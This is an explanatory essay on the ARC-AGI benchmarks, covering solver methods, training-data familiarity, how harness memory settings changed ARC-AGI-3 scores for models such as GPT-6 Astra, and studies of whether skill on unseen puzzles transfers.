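In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored over 75% on ARC-AGI-1. Language models had previously done poorly on it while their scores on other benchmarks soared. Some people took this as a sign of the limits of scaling up models, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but using them meant that the model had seen this kind of task before. The rules of the hidden puzzles were still new, and earlier models had done far worse even though their developers could have used the same public puzzles.

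The breakthrough carried over poorly to ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. Differences between the preview and the released model may explain part of the drop, but a drop that large must be mostly due to the harder puzzles.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. By December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 per puzzle, and 54% for Gemini 3 Pro, in a harness built by Poetiq, at about $30 per puzzle. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* put GPT-5.6 Sol above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a negligible cost.

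Entrants in the offline contest can't use those models. The NVARC team won in 2025 with 24.03%. ARC Prize published the 2026 results on December 4, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Four teams, including Chen's, passed the 85% needed to unlock the Grand Prize. On 120 puzzles, a score near 90% has a standard error of almost three points, so we can't tell from these scores whether Chen's system or Opus 5 is better at ARC-AGI-2.

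In December 2025 ARC Prize believed that accuracy on these puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, but that efficiency still needed new science and ideas. A year later, four systems had reached the target on the contest's limited hardware. Either the new ideas came quickly or efficiency was more of an engineering problem than ARC Prize had thought.

### Refinement loops

Many of the strongest solvers use a refinement loop, which repeatedly revises a candidate solution in response to feedback. The demonstrations provide the feedback, because a solver can check a rule against them without knowing the answer to the test. For the invented puzzle, a loop might run as follows:

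1. A language model writes a program that keeps the topmost shape and gives it the color of the odd cell.
2. The harness runs the program on both demonstrations. The first output is right and the second is wrong.
3. The model gets the error back and writes a new version that keeps the largest shape.
4. The new program reproduces both demonstrations, so the harness runs it on the test input and submits the result.

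*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses a language model to write the first programs, then a genetic search instead of a language model to revise them. One prize-winning entry from 2025 evolved solutions written as rules in ordinary language rather than code.

Reasoning models do something similar when they propose a rule, find that it fails and try another. Longer reasoning isn't always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while its more thorough Deep Think mode used 138,000. But Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost per puzzle.

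A program can reproduce every demonstration and still be wrong. If the invented puzzle had only its first demonstration, the "topmost shape" program would have passed the check and failed the test. In practice, though, Nguyen and Trinh found that answers from programs that passed the check were usually right.

### Test-time training

Test-time training refines the model's own weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. It produced the winning scores in the 2024 and 2025 contests. The developer first trains a language model on a large number of grid puzzles so that it can write out answer grids. NVARC used an open model with at most four billion parameters and 3.26 million training samples, many of them variations on the same synthetic puzzles. The details differ between systems, but a typical run on a hidden puzzle goes like this:

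1. The software sets aside one demonstration as a practice question and treats the others as its demonstrations. Three demonstrations give three practice questions with known answers.
2. It rotates, mirrors and recolors them. The eight possible orientations turn three questions into 24, even before any recoloring.
3. It trains a small set of additional weights on these questions.
4. The adjusted model proposes several answers to the real test. The software ranks them by how probable the model finds each one when the puzzle is rotated or mirrored, and submits the top two.
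5. The software starts the next puzzle with a fresh set of additional weights.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested on ARC-AGI-1 whether the extra training only gives the model more practice with grids. When the training demonstrations had the same structure but wrong answers, the gain vanished, so the model must have been learning something from the correct ones.

### Whether this is learning in Chollet's sense

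If a system fails a puzzle but solves it after training on three demonstrations, it has learned a new skill from very little experience of that puzzle. Chollet's measure scores this kind of learning highly.

However, NVARC's model had trained on millions of samples before the test, and whatever that training contributed to a solution counts as priors. The system also does not carry what it learns from one puzzle to the next, because it resets its weights each time. A person who had solved a hundred of these puzzles would probably solve the next one faster.

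CompressARC, which won a 2025 paper prize, is closer to what Chollet had in mind. It is a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the shortest description of the grids, on the principle that a rule that compresses the demonstrations well will probably also give the right answer. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, at about 20 minutes each, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Because its only prior knowledge is what its designers built into the network's structure, it could be more intelligent by Chollet's measure than systems that score several times higher.

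Contest scores also depend on engineering that has little to do with learning. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, from 26.81% to 44.03%. They fine-tuned the model, but most of the gain came from making better use of the 12-hour time limit. They capped the length of its reasoning, gave every test input one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and had the model write programs that they could check on the demonstrations. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the original model with no time limit, so most of this work recovered performance that the model had lost to the time limit. Their best score, 56.67%, came from a larger open model with parts removed to free up memory.

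### Familiarity with the format

When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are the correct ARC codes, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. A model guessing which of ten colors went with each digit would get both right about once in 90 tries. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

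This is strong evidence that the model was familiar with the format, but not that hidden answers had leaked, because the public puzzles are enough to teach a model the color codes. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether the developer had prepared for the test deliberately, or how much the familiarity helped. It was concerned that the public and hidden puzzles are so similar that a model trained on enough public data can overfit to the hidden ones without having seen them. If so, a high score is weaker evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles.

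Nguyen and Trinh gave NVARC's model further training on 1,920 records of real puzzles, and its average score rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also made 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 different rules, but no version of the model trained on these did better than the one trained on real puzzles. This counts against the idea that developers can reach any score simply by generating more practice puzzles, but it isn't decisive, because the model had already had a lot of practice and the synthetic puzzles were unlike the real ones. In the public evaluation set, about 70% of outputs have the same dimensions as the input, compared with 10% in the synthetic set.

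ARC Prize also claimed more broadly that the reasoning of AI systems is tied to their knowledge, while human reasoning is independent of it. The contrast seems overdrawn, since people also reason better about subjects they know well. ARC Prize argued that AI could by then reliably automate any field in which the model has enough relevant knowledge and its answers can be checked, citing gold-medal results in mathematics and perfect scores in a programming contest.

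Success in well-covered fields isn't enough to show that a system's reasoning depends on knowledge, because a system whose reasoning didn't depend on it would succeed there too. Showing this also requires failures where coverage is thin. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, is one such failure, though later models have done much better.

### Small systems that also score

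Some systems do fairly well on ARC and can do nothing else. Vakde trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) from scratch for 67 cents, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger one that took just over four hours to train and test on a single graphics processor. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper prize in 2025, starts with a guess at the answer and revises it up to 16 times. Faisal mentions another model trained from scratch, which has 76 million parameters and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

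AlexNot, by Case and Danger, uses evolutionary search, with no neural network, to find short programs that explain the demonstrations. Pattern-matchers for ideas from core knowledge guide the search. A person can read every step of its reasoning. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costs $0.000035.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
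| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| Model reported by Faisal | 76 million | not reported | 35.69% |
| AlexNot | none | not reported | 13.33% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. Cognizant's and AlexNot's scores are on public evaluation puzzles, which developers can study while they adjust their systems. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's solver and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they take as a sign that neural and symbolic methods work better together. The evidence for that is weak, because NVARC's model averaged 28.96% without AlexNot in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and repeated runs of the same setup had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

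None of these systems could answer a question about history or write an email, so a score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 or 36% on ARC-AGI-2 is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Cognizant's model also works well partly because its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it, which Chollet would count as the developers' knowledge.

The argument is weaker for scores above 90%. None of the small systems comes close to that on ARC-AGI-2, and the harder puzzles may need broader abilities. Specialized systems may also catch up, since the best score in the table is more than four times what the Tiny Recursive Model scored in 2025.

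### What failure showed

Case and Danger say that Chollet meant his benchmark to detect only the bare minimum of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently), not AGI. On that view, ARC is an easy test, and failing it should be more informative than passing it.

How much we learn from a failure depends on why the system failed. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that the puzzles are visual, although most approaches have treated them as a language problem. A person given the invented puzzle as one long string of digits might well miss the square. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start out 50% confident that a system has general ability, and that a system without it would fail ARC 95% of the time. If a generally able system would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers our confidence to about 10%. If trouble reading grids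 would make even an able system fail half the time, a failure lowers our confidence only to about 34%.

The failures of language models from 2019 to 2024 were probably still good evidence against human-level general intelligence. A person who found a grid of digits hard to read could redraw it with pencil and paper, and a system that can't find a way around such an obstacle lacks something that most definitions of AGI would require. Failure was much weaker evidence about what later models could do. For example, o3's score of 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 did not reflect a lasting limit, as later models showed within 14 months.

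Chollet says that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A model that fails one such task doesn't meet this criterion, however well it does on ARC-AGI-2. Even after a model passes every existing test, it might fail a new one, so ARC Prize has to keep looking for new kinds of task.

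## Unseen interactive games in ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC Prize's earlier benchmarks were puzzles that came with solved examples. Its third, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. The best models scored below 1% that spring, and in November one model scored 100%. But the same model scored about 30 points lower in a harness that keeps less of its earlier thinking, and people disagree about which score better reflects its ability.

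### Learning a game by playing it

In the game cd82, the player sees a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. One button turns the container and another pours paint, but the buttons have no labels. After a few moves, a person might guess that the aim is to reproduce the picture, notice that the container has to point the right way, and plan a series of turns and pours. ARC Prize wants to test every part of this process: exploring, modeling how the game works, setting a goal and planning how to reach it.

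*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. A game can offer up to five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games require only core knowledge, so they don't use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules the player has already discovered.

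To check that the games were different enough, ARC Prize compared the programs that solve them. If a single program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. ARC Prize also tested levels with random play to make sure nobody could get far by luck.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 private ones. The public games have 183 levels in total, according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different rules, to prevent the overfitting it suspected on the earlier puzzles. For a model that has practiced on the public games, the rules of a hidden game will be new but the kind of task will be familiar.

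### Scoring by the number of actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The baseline is the middle person's number of actions, or that of the slower of the middle two. The score is:

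$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{baseline actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize caps this at 115%. Suppose five people completed a level in 18, 24, 30, 41 and 66 actions. The baseline is 30, so an agent that takes 50 actions scores (30/50)², or 36%. An agent that takes 60 scores 25%. Restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains, but thinking doesn't. An agent can therefore imagine thousands of moves before making one without lowering its score.

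Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of games an agent can solve. An agent that finished every game with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score 7.8%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so Alberto was wrong to conclude from Sol's score that it solves fewer than one game in ten.

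To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It considers the effect negligible, since such a slow agent could score at most 4% on that level. But agents have to complete the levels in order, so one stopped on level 2 also loses any chance of doing well on later levels.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people out of ten solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records for the public games to estimate that the average tester scored 48%. The gap between people and models in spring 2026 was therefore still huge, but smaller than a comparison of 100% with 1% suggests.

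The forum commenter momom2 thinks the scoring hides superhuman play. It does, because no game can earn more than 100%, however few actions the agent needs. momom2 also thinks the scoring is close to a binary test of whether a system matches the best humans. That seems overstated, because models have since scored 8%, 30% and 63%.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the scoring rules were stricter until April 14, 2026, with the second-best person on each level as the baseline and a cap of 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the rules changed so that one unusually quick run would not set the standard and one poor level would not hold back a player who did well on all the others. The change made little difference to models that could barely play. The best score at launch is 0.37% in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI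 that matches untrained humans* and 0.50% in the revised paper.

### Why models failed in spring 2026

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the findings.

Most often, the models identified what a single action did but not how the game worked as a whole. By its fourth move in cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified one button that turned the container, and by its sixth, another that poured paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container before dipping it.

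The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 suggested that a game about key combinations might be Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In other runs, the models treated the games as Tetris, Pong or Frogger and wasted moves by following the wrong rules.

Completing a level could entrench a model's mistaken theory of the game, because the models didn't check why they had succeeded. The game ka59 is about matching and pushing shapes. Opus 4.7 completed its first level in 37 actions while believing that a click would teleport its character. On the second level, it took this theory for granted, kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

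Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize wrote that Opus had "compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory", while GPT-5.5 struggled to compress its own at all. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly noticed a mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on what it had noticed.

The Decoder expects critics to cite these failures as evidence that language models only match patterns. But a model could also fail to connect observations because it forgot its reasoning after every move, and OpenAI later found that ARC Prize's harness made OpenAI's models forget in this way. Forgetting doesn't explain the mistake in ka59 well, because the model kept its teleportation theory from one level to the next.

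### What the harness keeps between moves

Scores began to rise in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and about two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level, and wrote some of the rules as algebra. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to better reasoning. But Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, so it could have trained it on similar games. Opus 5 also made a smaller gain on a private set of puzzle games by another designer.

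OpenAI's researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. They suspected the harness. As they describe it, a move in ARC Prize's harness went like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current screen as text, together with a record of earlier moves and the model's brief notes.
2. The model reasons privately and then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
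3. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the record, but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the conversation is longer than 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 screens. Opus 4.7 took 37 actions on the first level of ka59. By the third level of a game, a model may no longer have access to the moves from which it learned the rules.

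OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. With retained reasoning, the model can see its earlier private reasoning when it makes its next move. With compaction, the software summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much output.

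The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games, with OpenAI's settings, to Opus 5's 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. In ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the ratio between the two scores were the same with OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5.

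Chollet replied that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" are off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize calls this state opaque, so apparently the harness can pass it back to the model, but no one outside the company that provides the model can read it.

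### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was tested in both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
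|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort in the Standard harness, but almost not at all in the Provider Adapter. Higher effort also made the runs cheaper in most cases, because Astra needed fewer moves. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none. That is odd if the adapter helps mainly by preserving private reasoning, since there should be little to preserve at that setting. Compaction or the working that Astra writes in its replies may matter more than OpenAI suggests.

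Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If ARC Prize counted every level, Astra must have achieved this with the Provider Adapter. An agent that beat the baseline on 96% of levels could lose at most about 8 points on the rest, even if they were all final levels, so it could not have scored as low as 62.7%. The median covers only people who completed the level, which makes the result more impressive than if it covered all testers.

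ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do this a few months earlier.

Measured by cost rather than actions, Astra was still far less efficient than a person. At 99.9%, it cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $20 per game, based on $115 to $140 for a session in which they completed about nine games and $5 for each game they solved. *ARC-AGI-3* calls it an "opinionated decision" to represent time, data, computing and risk by the number of actions alone.

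People often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made this comparison in its own launch coverage, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold increase in eight weeks. The harness can't account for that increase, though training on similar games might account for part of it.

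### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize tries to give every test-taker the same procedure. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by putting human knowledge into the harness, the software around its model. To show how easily a harness can raise a score this way, ARC Prize published one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves made by people.

In a more realistic example, researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its history by writing Python code. On a version of the public game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another public game, BP35, it scored 0% both times. The researchers had developed the harness on three games, apparently not including TR87 or BP35, and had not seen the full public set. These results suggest that the gains from such harnesses carry over to some unseen games but not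 others, whereas ARC Prize concluded that they don't carry over.

ARC Prize also took the result as evidence that models can read the screen well enough. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. A score of 97.1% on one game rules out a perception problem in that game, but it is little evidence of whether models have one in BP35.

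The common harness may handicap models by discarding their reasoning after every move, which forces them to rely on notes. ARC Prize's human testers did not face this restriction, and the human baseline would surely have been worse if they had. The harness may also handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as part of the conversation, so discarding it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. There was also a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

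Taking good notes is a real ability, and a very capable system should be able to cope with a poor memory. But a company choosing a model for its staff will use it with memory turned on, so a score in the Standard harness may be a poor guide to how useful the model will be.

### Whether the ability belongs to the model

*ARC-AGI-3* says that the official leaderboard won't use a harness, meaning one designed for the games. Some software always has to show the model the screen, decide what to keep and carry out the moves. Every score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and the Standard harness affects the result just as the Provider Adapter does.

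How much credit a model deserves for its score depends on what the harness contributes. A harness that replays human moves contains the solution, so the model deserves no credit. A harness that gives the model tools for analyzing grids contributes some of the designer's understanding, which Chollet would count as the developer's knowledge. The Provider Adapter returns the model's own thoughts to it. This adds no new skill, unlike giving someone a calculator, which is how Burnell and colleagues described gains from a harness. It seems fair to credit Astra with the 99.9%, as long as we describe it as the score of Astra with a working memory.

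Models can only be compared using scores from the same harness, and which model is better may depend on the harness. ARC Prize published the final results for 2026 on December 4. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model to score 100% with a provider adapter. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 100% for GPT-6.2, and 97.72% for Fable 5.2, but doesn't name the harness. Faisal is the source for all the Standard scores in this table except GPT-6 Astra's.

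| Model | Standard harness | Higher reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Provider Adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish the models. The Standard scores still distinguish them, but they partly measure how well a model manages without its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's list also puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the Standard harness in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95% from the Provider Adapter, which makes progress look faster than it was in either harness.

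Smaller models still do badly on the games, even when they are good at the older puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. These gaps suggest that the games require something the puzzles don't, although a harness with poor memory could cause some of the difference.

A good harness can greatly improve a small model's score. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest for systems that run offline with 72.56%, according to Faisal, more than twice what Opus 5 scored in July on a different set of hidden games. ARC Prize describes the team's June entry, The Duck, which ran an open model with 27 billion parameters and let it treat each game as a coding problem. The model wrote Python, took an action, looked at the result and wrote more code. The team found that its handmade tools lowered the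 score and that the model did better when it improvised. But the entrants designed their systems for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than those of a model without special preparation. Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3.

### Whether Astra's result shows AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the 99.9% as the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't mention the 62.7% alongside it. Some press coverage then discussed whether AGI had arrived. ARC Prize said that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, disputed that it was.

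ARC Prize said in March that a system would beat the benchmark if it matched people's action efficiency, on average, across the hidden games. Astra did this on the semi-private games with the Provider Adapter. But ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that people can learn, and the games test only how quickly a system learns small, silent worlds with a few buttons. A perfect score would not show whether the system could learn to teach a class or repair a boiler.

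The result settles less under other definitions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that it doesn't show whether Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's definition, and that OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, a test based on paid work. Under the human-range definition, remembering one's reasoning during a game differs from retaining for months what one has learned.

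The result does weaken one argument against AGI. In spring 2026 a skeptic could point to games that many ordinary people solved in under ten minutes but no model could play. By September that example no longer applied to the best system. A skeptic now has to find another task that is easy for people but hard for AI, or argue that OpenAI's preparation for this kind of game explains the score.

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. ARC Prize thinks AI has shown it can exhaustively work through open problems that have been stated formally, so coming up with ideas is a natural thing to test next.

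It may be hard to keep such a test easy for people. Two people out of ten could finish each ARC-AGI-3 game without training, but most people rarely invent anything that nobody has thought of before. If ordinary people also fail ARC-AGI-4, a model's failure won't show that it lacks something they have. If they succeed, the designers will have to explain why ideas that several untrained people came up with in an afternoon count as new.

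## Whether success on unseen tasks carries over to other tasks

GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of a small game that comes without instructions about as efficiently as people can. This is good evidence of general ability only if systems that do well on such games also do well on other tasks. A model might learn a rule well enough to answer one question about it but no others, or learn a hundred rules without getting any faster at learning the next one.

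### One rule, five uses

In the invented ARC puzzle, the rule was to keep the largest shape and give it the color of the odd cell. Someone who understands this rule can also make up a new example or notice when another person's example is wrong. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether five AI models could do such things with the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The model saw the usual demonstrations and then had to use the rule in five ways, each in a fresh conversation:

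- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it, without changing too much
- look at an output grid and find an input that would produce it

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84% and 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but Gemini managed all five uses on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but managed all five uses on more puzzles (39% against 21%).

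Part of the drop comes from requiring all five uses to be right. A model that succeeds at each use 85% of the time, with failures falling at random, gets all five right only 44% of the time. Models are also inconsistent between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

Beger and colleagues tested whether varied questions catch failures that repetition would miss, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had managed all five uses of the rule. Asking for each use once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking for a single use five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of making up a new pair, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%, close enough that the failures look more like unreliability than a half-learned rule. But choosing puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already managed every use leaves out the ones where a half-learned rule is most likely.

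Models also gave wrong answers about rules that they had programmed correctly. On the public puzzles, the program's output differed from the model's own answer in 79% of those cases. A high rate is expected, because a correct program's output has to differ from nearly every wrong answer. Beger and colleagues leave formal measurements of people to future work, so we can't tell how often a person who solved a puzzle would make a mistake on one of the five uses.

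Results were much worse on 50 new handmade puzzles. No model managed all five uses on more than 8% of them. When judging pairs, MiniMax scored 14%, less than the 16% it would have got by always answering that a pair breaks the rule. Some of the models had probably trained on the public puzzles, which may explain part of the gap. But the new puzzles were also harder and came with more convincing wrong examples. All five models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

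### What a system keeps from earlier puzzles

The ARC contest solvers that train on each puzzle don't carry what they learn over to the next. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) examines whether a system that can keep what it learns gets better with experience.

Their main test is a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule comes up eight times with new grids, often after a long gap. The system sees a label for the rule and an input grid, and has to pay for anything else. A demonstration costs one point and so does a wrong answer, up to eight of each, and failing the puzzle costs 16. After the stream, the researchers freeze the system. They give it 100 new grids that follow the old rules and 100 puzzles whose rules it has never met. They compare its costs with those of a copy whose memory they wipe before every puzzle:

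$$\text{share saved} = \frac{\text{cost without memory} - \text{cost with memory}}{\text{cost without memory}}$$

If the wiped copy spends 10 points per puzzle and the experienced one spends 7, experience has saved 30%. The results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, depended on what it kept:

| What the system kept | Saved on old rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
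| Demonstrations it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its weights | 57% | 29% |

Only the last figure for unseen rules is clearly different from zero (95% confidence interval 23% to 35%).

The notes helped little even on old rules, partly because of the harness. GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, wrote down a rule for every task. But the harness showed it only six notes, chosen before the next task was known, so the model saw the right rule on just 40 of 154 returns. When Lenton and colleagues told GLM to write, check and store a program for each rule, it saved 74% on old rules but only 7% on unseen ones, and that 7% could be noise.

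A program that recolors the largest shape does not help with a puzzle about mirror images. The software that generates the training puzzles builds all 400 rules from 160 basic operations, so a system could in principle have stored these more general operations and recombined them. No system did so with any measurable effect. In one run, GLM solved 98% of the stream and wrote all the notes and programs for Qwen, but Qwen still did no better on unseen rules.

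Lenton and colleagues changed Qwen's weights by training it to imitate what GLM would do in situations Qwen had reached. This can change how the model approaches any puzzle, without the model having to find the right note and work out how it applies. After the training, Qwen solved between 47 and 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles, up from 18.

Some of that gain came from learning to use the harness. The untrained Qwen had solved 31 without the harness, so the harness was lowering its score. Expert instructions raised its score in the harness only to between 22 and 33, which suggests that it also learned something about the puzzles from training. Training on 50 rules instead of 25 raised the saving on unseen rules to 40%, but training on 100 did no better.

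Qwen improved this much by copying a stronger model. Attempts to train it without a teacher failed, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve this much from its own experience. The unseen puzzles were also the same kind of task, with new rules. Most of the runs used small models, and stronger ones may write more useful notes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, didn't measurably improve on unseen rules in any of three harnesses either. If this holds more widely, an agent with fixed weights and a notebook may get better at the jobs it repeats without getting better at new ones.

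### One factor behind many benchmarks

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could produce this pattern. If scores for arithmetic, vocabulary and puzzles rise and fall together, one number per person can summarize most of the information in all three. The psychologist Charles Spearman called this number *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which applies the method to 39 models and 14 benchmarks, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes these correlations, not simply how many abilities someone has.

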